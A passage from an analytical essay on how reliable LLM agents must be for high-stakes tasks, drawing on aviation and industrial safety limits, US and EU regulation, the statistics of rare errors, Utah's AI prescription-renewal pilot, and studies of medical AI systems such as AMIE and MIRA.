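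The break-even point is disputable because it assumes that convenience for 10,000 people makes up for one person being poisoned. Anyone who rejects that assumption needs a limit on dangerous doses that stays the same however many renewals are correct. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses limits of this kind, classifying failures by severity and setting a separate limit for each class. The figures below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

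| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | about $10^{-3}$ |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | about $10^{-5}$ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about $10^{-7}$ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about $10^{-9}$ |

Rabanser and colleagues, like many others, quote the last row as a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The FAA applies it to each failure condition, meaning a particular way the aircraft's systems can fail, not to the aircraft as a whole. The number comes from British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a limit of $10^{-7}$ per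 flight hour for all such causes together. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so they assumed at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each $10^{-9}$.

A hospital could set its own limits in the same way. If it wanted an agent to make a tenth as many severe errors as the doctors in Avery's study, it could allow one in 5,500 prescriptions. If its staff then listed 20 ways for a renewal to go severely wrong and divided the allowance equally, the limit for each would be one in 110,000. This method is weak because a language model can fail in ways that nobody thought to list. Demonstrating a rate that low would also take a very large number of cases.

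The FAA also requires more than meeting a probability target. No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, and the agency warns that its figures are neither goals for the accident rate nor sufficient evidence of safety on their own. Aircraft makers reach the required probabilities mainly by designing aircraft so that a catastrophe requires several failures at once. For an agent that renews prescriptions, the equivalent would be a dose limit in the pharmacy's ordinary software. If the agent orders a dangerous dose once in 1,000 renewals and the limit independently stops 99% of those orders, a dangerous dose gets through once in 100,000 renewals. The agent's error rate can then be 100 times the rate allowed for the whole service.

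### What safety integrity levels measure

Factories and chemical plants use another set of targets, from IEC 61508, a standard for electronic systems that carry out safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a pipe gets too high. Each safety integrity level (SIL) is a band of allowed failure rates. The band limits the probability of failing when needed for functions that are rarely needed (The 61508 Association, *SIL Calculations*, 2024), and dangerous failures per hour for functions in frequent or constant use (chart from the equipment maker PR electronics).

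| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

In the February version of their paper, Rabanser and colleagues describe SIL 4 as a failure probability below $10^{-5}$, which is ten times stricter than SIL 4 requires on the per-demand scale. It is also lower than anyone may claim for a single system. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sets the floor at $10^{-5}$ per demand in its standard *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), and considers that the best that fairly complex systems can achieve.

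In the renewal example, the check for drug interactions, rather than the whole agent, is the closest match to a safety function. If one request in 100 involves a dangerous interaction and the check misses one in 1,000 of those, a dangerous renewal gets through once in 100,000 requests. In a clinic for patients with kidney disease, where perhaps one request in ten is dangerous, the same check would let through ten times as many.

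The 61508 Association works through a system that shuts a pipe when the pressure rises. It has three sensors, duplicated electronics and two valves, either of which can stop the flow. The first calculation gives one failure in 777 demands. More cautious assumptions about faults that hit several parts together raise the failure rate to one in 717, and allowing for faults that the yearly test misses raises it to one in 295. By the same formulas, one valve alone would fail about once in 105 demands, and two fully independent valves about once in 8,000. The example assumes that 10% of valve faults affect both valves, which raises the pair's failure rate to about one in 950. Two copies of one language model probably share much more than 10% of their faults, so adding a second copy should help even less than adding a second valve.

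Engineers can calculate such figures because valves and sensors wear out at measurable rates. IEC says that engineers cannot in general quantify the probability of systematic failures, which come from design mistakes, and it allows a manufacturer to claim the target if it has followed all the required development practices. A language model's misreadings look far more like design mistakes than worn valves, so nobody can currently calculate an agent's SIL from the failure rates of its parts.

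The standard also doesn't set the level a task needs. IEC leaves that to each industry, and excludes medical equipment that follows a separate series, IEC 60601. The draft of the next edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), sorts artificial intelligence software into three classes. It covers class I, and class II if the developer meets extra requirements, but has no such provision for class III, which is for software that existing safety methods cannot adequately cover. An LLM agent probably falls into class III. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

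### Is it enough to match a person?

A simpler proposal is to require only that an agent make no more mistakes than the people who do the job now. Utah, for example, compared its renewal agent with pharmacists and telehealth services. An equal error rate justifies using the agent only if five other things are true:

1. The present service is acceptable.
2. The agent's mistakes are no worse in kind than people's.
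3. Its mistakes are no more correlated across cases.
4. The patients or clients it serves are comparable with those behind the human figures.
5. Someone answers for the harm.

The present service may not be good enough. Patients tolerate a severe error in one prescription in 550 partly because they have no better choice, and software, which doesn't get tired, might do much better. A clinic that only requires an agent to match its doctors could lock in a poor standard. However, rejecting the agent does not reduce the doctors' errors, and it can leave patients with no service at all.

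Suppose a clinic receives 10,000 renewal requests a year and its doctors have time for 7,500. The doctors are right 98% of the time, and a wrong renewal does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good ($H=9B$). If an agent with a 97% success rate handles the other 2,500, it adds a net benefit of $1{,}750B$ a year, even though its error rate is 3% and the doctors' is 2%. If the clinic waits a year for the agent to match the doctors, patients lose that whole benefit. But the 75 patients who get a wrong renewal from the agent would have been safer with none, and the benefit goes to the other 2,425. Doctors accept similar tradeoffs when they prescribe drugs with side effects, usually after the patient has consented. The clinic should at least tell patients that an agent will handle their request and how often it is wrong.

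Agents may also make different kinds of mistakes from doctors. A doctor who is unsure of a dose may leave a note or call the pharmacy, but an agent can submit a tenfold overdose that looks like any other order. Pharmacists have learned to look for doctors' mistakes and may miss ones that no doctor would make. However, the harness can force an agent to run a drug interaction check every time, which a doctor may forget to do at the end of a long day. Measurement is needed to tell which effect is larger. Because the mistakes may differ, agents should have to match doctors' error rates within each severity class, so that fewer spelling mistakes cannot offset extra dangerous doses.

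Correlated errors are the hardest problem for the parity argument, because an agent can make many of them at once. A hospital that can treat one case of potassium poisoning a month may not cope with 50 in a weekend. Introducing the agent slowly limits the damage. If staff would notice a fault within a week, an agent that handles 100 renewals a day can make at most 700 bad ones before they stop it, compared with 70,000 for one that handles 10,000 a day. A slow introduction helps less with harms that take months to appear.

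Comparisons between agents and doctors most easily mislead when the two treat different kinds of patients. Suppose doctors make mistakes in 1% of easy cases and 21% of hard ones, and a fifth of cases are hard. Their overall error rate is 5%. An agent that takes only easy cases and gets 3% wrong looks better than the doctors, but its error rate is three times theirs on easy cases. Comparing both on the same mix of cases, ideally by assigning patients to one or the other at random, avoids this problem. It also arises in finance, where an agent may get the companies with clean accounts while senior analysts get the difficult ones.

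When a doctor makes a serious mistake, the patient can sue, and the doctor can lose their licence. An agent has no licence, and its vendor's contract may make the clinic liable for its mistakes. Liability affects future error rates as well as compensation, because a vendor that has to pay for mistakes has a reason to look for them after each change of model. Without that reason, a vendor may let an agent that once matched doctors get worse. Legislators or the parties to a contract can fix this without changing the software, by making the vendor or the clinic liable and requiring insurance.

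It is therefore reasonable to require an agent that works on a limited scale to match human reliability, if both are tested on the same cases and their errors are compared separately for each severity class. A lower standard is enough where people would otherwise get no service, but an agent that can repeat one severe mistake across thousands of patients before anyone notices needs a higher one.

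### What the law requires

US law on medical software depends more on how a doctor is meant to use the software than on how often it is right. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) device rules. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance from January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software must meet four criteria to qualify. One is that it must not analyse medical images or signals, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. Two others are that it must work with medical information, such as a patient's records, and make recommendations to a health professional.

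The last criterion matters most for agents. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the software must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, rather than rely primarily on the software. An agent that approves prescription renewals alone could not qualify even if it never made a mistake, because no professional reviews each case, whereas an agent that lists a patient's drug interactions and shows its sources could qualify with any error rate. Because the criterion concerns intended use, software could meet it even though a hurried doctor may sign whatever it suggests.

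The FDA also says that its existing policies still cover device software meant for patients or caregivers. According to Covington, critics considered the 2022 version of the guidance, which the 2026 version replaced, stricter than the statute. Commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision as a way to promote AI innovation, but *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the new guidance never specifically mentions AI.

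The FDA sets no general numerical reliability threshold for software that it regulates as a medical device. For most devices that need FDA clearance, the manufacturer gets it by showing that the device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. Because this compares the device with another product rather than with a doctor, it may not show whether patients would be better off with existing care.

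The European Union's AI Act comes closer to regulating reliability directly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those embedded in products. The later date probably applies to most software that counts as a medical device.

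The Act lists assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so a bank's lending agent must meet Article 15 from December 2027. Valuing a company and testing a scientific hypothesis are not on the list. Bank supervisors have separate rules on the risk of relying on models, but a laboratory that uses an agent to analyse sleep data may face no legal requirement on the agent's accuracy.

Article 15 does not specify what level of accuracy is appropriate. The provider of a high-risk system must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Technical standards may later narrow the choice, but until then each provider picks its own metric and level and must be able to defend them to a regulator.

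## How many cases it takes to show that serious errors are rare

Suppose a clinic will accept at most one serious error in 10,000 prescription renewals. It tries an agent on 500 renewals and sees no serious errors. An agent that meets the limit would very probably get this result, but an agent that makes a serious error once in 1,000 renewals, ten times the limit, would still have a 61% chance of getting it. The 500 renewals are therefore weak evidence that the agent meets the limit, and the clinic needs to know how many error-free cases would be enough.

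### The rule of three

Let $q$ be the chance of a serious error in each case, and suppose the cases are independent. The chance of $n$ clean cases in a row is $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $q$ is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-q) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $q$, $\ln(1-q)$ is almost exactly $-q$, so

$$q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

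Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate of serious errors were above $3/n$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ cases would be less than 1 in 20. The probability that the rate is below $3/n$ also depends on what one had reason to believe beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%. The rate may be far lower than $3/n$, which is not an estimate of it.

Turned round, the rule gives the number of clean cases needed to rule out a given rate.

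| Rate of serious errors to rule out | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 550, the rate of severe errors Avery found among English doctors | 1,650 |
| 1 in 5,500, a tenth of that | 16,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 110,000, the limit for each of 20 ways to fail | 330,000 |

One serious error during the test raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3. A clinic that sees one error therefore needs about 47,000 cases in total to show a rate below 1 in 10,000.

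Good agents can also fail the test. An agent with a true serious-error rate of 1 in 20,000, half of what the clinic allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 cases without a serious error. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. To pass fairly dependably, an agent needs an error rate of about a tenth of the limit.

### Utah's pilot

Utah let Doctronic's agent start renewing prescriptions with little evidence of how well it does this. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, signed in October 2025. The company's attached proposal relies on a study by its own scientists of 500 urgent-care visits held by video or phone, not renewals. The agent's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of the visits, and the study found no clinical hallucinations, meaning invented medical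 content. By the rule of three, with none found in 500 visits, the true rate of hallucinations could still be as high as 0.6%, or one in 167.

After the identity check and the photograph of the label, the agent searches Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose, it escalates to a doctor licensed in Utah. Otherwise it asks what the drug is for and whether it still works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It then applies clinical guidelines and either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates. Pharmacists can see that an AI system produced the renewal, and they and the patient can ask for a doctor at any point.

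The original list of 192 drugs leaves out controlled substances and injections. It includes vitamin E and melatonin, but also apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots and can cause dangerous bleeding. Lisinopril and spironolactone, the pair that raises potassium, are on it too. The state later removed several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeats, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

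Published accounts disagree about how much of the agent's work doctors check. Nolan (2026), in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*, reports that doctors review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, after which the company samples 10% at random. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* puts the 10% sampling in phase two. The agreement differs from both:

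| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 in all | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the renewal |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the renewal has gone out |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The office's director can amend these terms in writing, so the company may have been describing a revised plan. But in April 2026 the state still described phase two as review soon after each prescription, with random sampling only in phase three. The bound also depends on whether the 250 renewals are a total or a count for each drug category. The drug list has nine categories, so 250 renewals in each would make 2,250 and lower the overall bound to 0.13%.

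Under the agreement's terms, no serious harm in the first 250 patients would put an upper limit of about 1.2% on the rate, and none in the first 1,250 would lower that limit to about 0.24%, or one patient in 417. Even that would not rule out a rate of one in 550, the figure for Avery's doctors. The comparison is rough, because Avery counted errors per prescribed item and not harm per patient. The first two phases could expose an agent that is dangerous to one patient in 50, but they cannot show that it is as safe as an ordinary doctor.

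In phase one, a doctor checks every renewal before it goes out, so an absence of harm is evidence about the agent and the doctor together. To learn about the agent alone, the state has to count the recommendations that would have done serious harm if nobody had stopped them.

### The early results

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The agent recommended a renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed in 91% of cases, and either the first or a second doctor agreed in 97%. Doctors judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious. For 1,000 requests, these percentages work out as follows.

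| What happened | Requests out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Agent recommended renewal, first doctor agreed | 655 |
| Agent recommended renewal, only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| Agent recommended renewal, neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| Agent escalated, doctor thought it right to | 193 |
| Agent escalated, doctor thought it overly cautious | 87 |

The number of requests would matter more than any of these percentages. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small and gives no count. If the sample had 250 requests, the agent recommended 180 renewals, and neither doctor agreed with about five of them. Even with no serious error among the 180, the upper bound on the serious error rate would be 1.7%.

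When the first doctor did not agree, it was usually because information was missing, not because of a known danger. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that these doctors wanted, for example, confirmatory laboratory results. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* shows that, at about three months, the company had rated none of the disagreements worse than "minor-to-moderate" risk. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents.

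This agreement rate is mildly reassuring about common errors, but it does not show whether patients were later harmed, for example by bleeding or fainting. The doctors judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered. If the agent never asked about a new drug, or the patient forgot to mention it, the doctor reading the transcript may have approved the same mistake. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, which needs good results to move to the next phase, though they may still have been scrupulous.

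The 97% is also biased upward, because a second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had not agreed, so the second opinion could only raise the total. A second doctor would probably have objected to some of the 91% that the first approved. If both doctors had to agree, the figure could not exceed 91%.

*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, makes a fairer comparison. It reports that reviewers agreed with the agent about as often as with each other. That is a reasonable sign that the agent's judgment falls within the normal range of medical opinion, but it also means that the reviews are a noisy measure. When doctors disagree with each other in several cases out of 100, their agreement or disagreement with the agent cannot reveal an error that occurs once in 10,000.

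The absence of reported incidents has a similar weakness, because some harms may go unreported. Doctronic must report any harm it becomes aware of, but a patient whose kidneys fail three months after a prescription renewal may never connect the two. If people report only a fraction $d$ of serious harms, no reports in $n$ cases give an upper bound of $3/(nd)$ on the rate of serious harm. If they report one harm in ten, no reports among 1,250 patients would give a bound of 2.4%, compared with 0.24% if they reported every harm.

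### The medical board's objection and the state's reply

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed the April letter asking the state to suspend the pilot, which they had learned about only after the system was live. They argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical judgment about dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that this is why the law reserves renewals for licensed practitioners. The board's chair, Alan Smith, speaking personally, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many patients' history or situation has changed when they return after six months. He was particularly worried about blood thinners, since a patient may have developed a stomach ulcer since the last prescription.

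The state refused a day later. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor reviewed every renewal, that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and that the office could change or cancel the pilot at any time. The state also promised that phase two would begin only after phase one had proved consistently safe.

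The reply is convincing about phase one, but the board's objection applies mostly to phase three, when the agent will send most renewals without a doctor seeing them. Whether phase one can justify that step depends on what "consistent safety" means. The agreement lists benchmarks, such as how often doctors agree with the agent, but sets no pass marks and no maximum rate of serious errors. The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until there is clear, independently validated evidence that they are safe. That position seems better, although it doesn't specify how much evidence would be enough.

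The state has responded to some of the criticism. In March, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which summarises a commentary by the Stanford health policy professor Michelle Mello, found no plans for an independent evaluation. The state has since started one, set up a working group with the board, and appointed Mello to an advisory group on AI in healthcare.

Doctronic had told Nolan that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one after seven months. In July, the company expected to move to full automation soon. On October 5, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported new pilots for work ranging from renewals to acne care. Four days later, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed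 Doctronic among the state's pilots. Doctronic's agreement ran for 12 months from October 24, 2025, and allowed one extension of up to a year.

### Why real cases count for less

The rule of three assumes that cases are drawn independently from the same population and handled by the same agent under the same conditions, but none of these assumptions holds in a real service.

The renewals are not independent, because patients come back. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people return almost at once for a second or third prescription. If 7,500 patients each make four requests, the clinic has 30,000 renewals. But if the agent misses a patient's kidney disease once, it will probably miss it all four times. In the extreme case, where each patient's four renewals are all safe or all unsafe, the 30,000 renewals provide only as much evidence as 7,500 independent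 ones, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,500. Faults in the agent create the same problem on a larger scale. If it mishandles one rare pair of drugs, cases without that pair provide no evidence of the fault, however many there are.

Early users of the service may also differ from later ones. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged in its May memorandum that it does not know how users select themselves. An agent might make a serious error once in 500 requests from patients on ten or more drugs and once in 100,000 from everyone else. If the first group grew from 1% of users to 10%, the average rate of serious errors would rise sevenfold even though the agent had not changed. A clinic can guard against this by counting errors separately for each group, but then each group needs its own thousands of cases. If one early patient in 20 takes a blood thinner, the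 first 250 include about 12 of them, and finding no serious errors in 12 patients is compatible with a serious error rate of 22%.

Conditions also change. Patients may learn which answers get them a renewal and which lead to a doctor. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the state thinks the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely. The drug list and the rules for the drugs on it are changing too. For blood thinners, the May memorandum proposed screening questions about bleeding before each renewal and a doctor's visit at around 90 days. These changes probably make the service safer, but they mean that earlier cases came from a somewhat different service.

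The most awkward change is to the model itself. Developers replace language models every few months, and a new version can fail on cases that the old one handled well, so strictly the count goes back to zero. After the early results, co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, which would reduce unnecessary escalations. The tuned agent would also approve cases that the tested agent would have passed to a doctor, and there is no safety record for those cases. According to TechTarget, Mello warned that vendors can make changes like this after approval without the scrutiny that the original system received.

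At 1,000 renewals a day, it takes a month to start again from zero and reach 30,000. If Doctronic had taken seven months to reach 250 patients, reaching 30,000 at that pace would take 70 years, which is longer than any model stays in use.

A company probably doesn't have to collect all its evidence again for a new version, because it can run that version on its stored cases and compare the decisions with the old version's. If the two versions differ in 1% of 30,000 cases, doctors need to review only those 300, and the evidence from the rest still applies. The method is weakest where the new version would have asked a different question, because the stored conversation doesn't contain an answer to it.

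A regulator that runs many pilots also has to allow for luck. Utah's slides mention about 40 new proposals. If 40 agents each had a serious error rate of 1%, which would be terrible for renewals, about three of them would still make no serious errors in their first 250 patients. A regulator that chose agents for expansion because they had made no serious errors would favour those three.

### The limits of testing

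Engineers faced the same problem three decades ago with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA researchers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing can show that such software fails rarely enough. The aviation limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this limit takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one computer and still 34 years on 10,000 computers running in parallel.

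Several less reliable parts can make a much more reliable system if they fail independently. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and never for a shared reason, they fail together far less often. But Butler and Finelli argued that showing this independence to the required precision would take as much testing as testing the whole system directly. The dose limit in the pharmacy's software, which cut dangerous orders from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, also relies on independence, but the assumption is easier to defend there because engineers can check a simple rule against every drug and dose on the list.

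Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean record should lead a rational person to expect. If that person starts with no view about the failure rate, treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the chance that the next $m$ cases are clean after $n$ clean ones is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

When $m=n$, this is about one half, so a clean record gives roughly even odds of another clean record of the same length. After 250 clean patients in Utah, the chance of getting through the next 1,000 without a serious error would be 20%.

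Most people would start from a more favourable view, because they have some reason to expect serious errors to be rare, such as the exclusion of controlled drugs. That gives better odds, but Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that the extra confidence then comes from the starting view and not from the test. To end up sure that failures are extremely rare, one has to be nearly sure at the outset, on grounds such as a simple design or a mathematical proof, and a language model has neither.

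Renewals do not need failure rates as low as aviation's, though, and time is less of an obstacle for agents than for flight software because a developer can run an agent on a million simulated patients in parallel. But somebody still has to know the right decision for each simulated patient, and the simulated patients have to forget their medicines and misdescribe their symptoms as real ones do. If an automated grader misses half of the serious errors, the upper bound on the serious error rate doubles.

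Testing the dangerous cases directly saves far more work. In the earlier example, one request in 100 involved a dangerous interaction. If serious errors can occur only in those requests, a clinic can collect 300 of them and check whether the agent misses any. No misses would bound the miss rate at 1% and the overall rate at 1 in 10,000, which would otherwise take 30,000 ordinary requests. This conclusion depends on the assumption that serious errors occur only in that group. The assumption is plausible for known interactions, but the test doesn't cover failures that nobody has thought of, which only ordinary use at scale is likely to reveal.

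### Staged release

Since nobody can show beforehand that serious errors are rare enough, a regulator can limit how many occur before somebody notices. In a staged release, the agent handles a few cases, then more, and the regulator can stop the release at each step. After $n$ cases without a serious error, the error rate could still be as high as $3/n$, so the next $m$ cases could include about $3m/n$ serious errors on average.

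Utah's stages grow quickly by this measure. If phase one has no serious errors, a rate at the upper bound would still mean 12 among the 1,000 patients of phase two. If phase two has none either, the new upper bound would mean 24 in the first 10,000 patients of phase three. These are worst cases compatible with the evidence, and the true numbers may well be close to zero. To keep the worst case at one serious error per stage, a regulator could increase the total number of cases by only a third each time. Going from 250 cases to 30,000 would then take 17 stages. Doubling the total each time would take seven stages, with up to three serious errors expected in each.

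During a gradual rollout, patients who cannot get an appointment go without their tablets. It is still easier to justify than expanding all at once, especially for patients who have another way to get a renewal. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before launch. Phase one could have supplied much of that data without exposing anyone to an unsupervised agent if the state had continued it for several thousand patients instead of 250.

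Once doctors stop reviewing every case, safety depends on monitoring, and random samples detect common faults much better than rare ones. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 renewals a month and doctors review a random 5% of them. If a fault affects 2% of renewals, it produces 200 bad ones a month. The sample will contain about ten of these, so the doctors should find the fault at the first review. If serious errors occur once in 1,000 renewals, there are ten a month, and the sample has a 40% chance of containing at least one. If they occur once in 10,000, the chance is 5%, and the doctors would wait 20 months on average to see one.

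Doctors could find more of the rare errors in the same hours if they mostly reviewed renewals for blood thinners and for patients taking many drugs, and kept a smaller random sample to catch unexpected errors. But the agent's transcripts won't show an ulcer that the patient never mentioned. To find such cases, the company has to call patients some weeks later or match its renewals against hospital admissions. The next stage also has to wait for those results, because a renewal that will put someone in hospital can still look safe twelve weeks into a 90-day supply.

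## Correct answers and better outcomes in medicine

The doctors who reviewed Utah's renewals judged whether each decision looked right, not whether the patient did well. The two can differ because many patients recover after a mediocre decision and some get worse after a good one. Studies of medical AI fall into four kinds, which differ mainly in how close they come to measuring a patient's health.

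| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions and written cases | Give the model a full description and mark its answer | Whether the model has the knowledge | Whether it can get the facts from a patient, and whether anyone acts on the answer |
| Simulated health records | Let an agent question a simulated patient and order tests in a copy of a hospital's software | Whether the agent can collect the facts and turn a decision into orders | How it copes with real patients and staff |
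| Supervised use with real patients | Let patients use the system while clinicians watch | Whether real people can use it, and which problems are common | Whether patients end up healthier, and how often rare harms occur |
| Outcome trials | Assign patients, clinicians or clinics at random and follow the patients | Whether the whole service changes health | Why it did or didn't, and effects too small or rare for the size of the trial |

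### Exam questions and written cases

Written tests are good for ruling out weak models, because a model that cannot recognise appendicitis from a complete description will not recognise it when a frightened patient forgets half the symptoms. They are much less useful for comparing models that pass, because current models score close to the maximum. *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses* graded 110 answers that five public chatbots gave in May 2026 to patients' questions about blood vessel disease and surgery. Although 107 of the answers got the top mark for agreement with guidelines, the researchers concluded that this did not establish that the answers were clinically sufficient or safe.

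In a more informative test, doctors get the written case and only some of them can use the model. O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, using the records of 107 patients who might have an inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists from a pool of nine assessed each case, one of them with help from AMIE, Google's experimental medical system. Specialists who didn't know which assessment was which preferred the assisted one in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%. They found clinically significant errors in 14 of the assisted assessments and 26 of the unassisted ones.

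The difference is large, but nobody's treatment depended on these assessments. The cardiologists also reported a hallucination that was probably clinically significant in 6.5% of cases. In another case, AMIE concluded that one of two measurements of a patient's heart function must be wrong because they disagreed. Both were right and differed because the patient had received treatment between the two tests, but AMIE had no access to the test dates.

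### A simulated emergency department

An agent in a hospital has to decide which questions to ask and which tests to run, whereas in a written case those decisions have already been made. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that tests whether an agent can make them. The agent, MIRA, works in a sealed copy of a hospital's record software. It questions a second language model that plays the patient and answers from the documented history. MIRA has 11 tools for tasks such as ordering tests, prescribing drugs, scheduling operations and admitting the patient.

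The researchers took 574 cases from a Boston hospital's records, all emergency patients with one of eight conditions. MIRA reached the recorded diagnosis in 88.9% of them. It correctly diagnosed 146 of 148 appendicitis cases but only 72.4% of pneumonia cases. Doctors also worked on 311 of the cases in the same simulator. On these, MIRA scored 87.8%, four board-certified doctors scored 78.1%, and a mixed group of six doctors, most of them junior, scored 71.1%.

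This comparison probably exaggerates MIRA's advantage over a real emergency department. The researchers kept only hospital stays in which the emergency department's diagnosis matched the final one, so that every case was solvable on the first day. The doctors who originally treated these patients had therefore diagnosed essentially all of them correctly. The doctors in the simulator did much worse, presumably because they couldn't see or touch the patient and had to work through an unfamiliar interface. They also requested only 28.3% of the blood tests that the hospital had run, while MIRA requested 51.1%. The simulator had no ready-made panels of tests, and selecting 40 tests one by one is tedious for a doctor but not for software. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), a follow-up that reran a later version of MIRA, adds that the simulated patient's instructions restricted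 what it disclosed about the emergency visit.

Ferber and colleagues also checked safety. A doctor reviewed the treatment of 56 patients and found no dangerous drug interactions and no doses unsuitable for weak kidneys. Such errors could still affect up to 5% of patients, by the rule of three. In a separate test on 80 constructed cases, MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed a hospital bed and 9 of the 42 who could have gone home. The researchers acknowledge that the underlying models may have seen some of the Boston records in training, and that real patients speak less coherently than the simulated one.

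Google has tested AMIE in a different simulation, with actors as patients. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, AMIE diagnosed 159 scenarios more accurately than primary care doctors did. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* extended the test to several visits per patient. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports that specialists rated AMIE's plan appropriate in 95% of first visits, compared with 72% for 21 primary care doctors, but the gap closed over later visits. Julie Jacko, a professor of health informatics at the University of Edinburgh, said that many of AMIE's advantages came from its plans being precise and complete, more than from clinical correctness. In *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, Topol called the MIRA and AMIE findings preliminary and said the tests were unlike real medicine.

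### Real patients, with a doctor watching

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with real patients at a Boston primary care clinic. Patients with an urgent appointment chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses, and their doctor received the transcript. Another doctor watched every conversation live and could stop it.

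One hundred patients finished the conversation with AMIE, and 98 of them went on to their appointment. The supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation, but they commented during one three times, once because AMIE had placed a patient's past surgery in the future. Eight weeks later, three doctors worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the records. That diagnosis was in AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities in 90% of cases, among its first three in 75%, and its top suggestion in 56%. Doctors who rated the diagnoses and treatment plans without knowing their origin found AMIE's about as good and as safe as the clinic's, but considered the clinic's plans more practical and better value for money.

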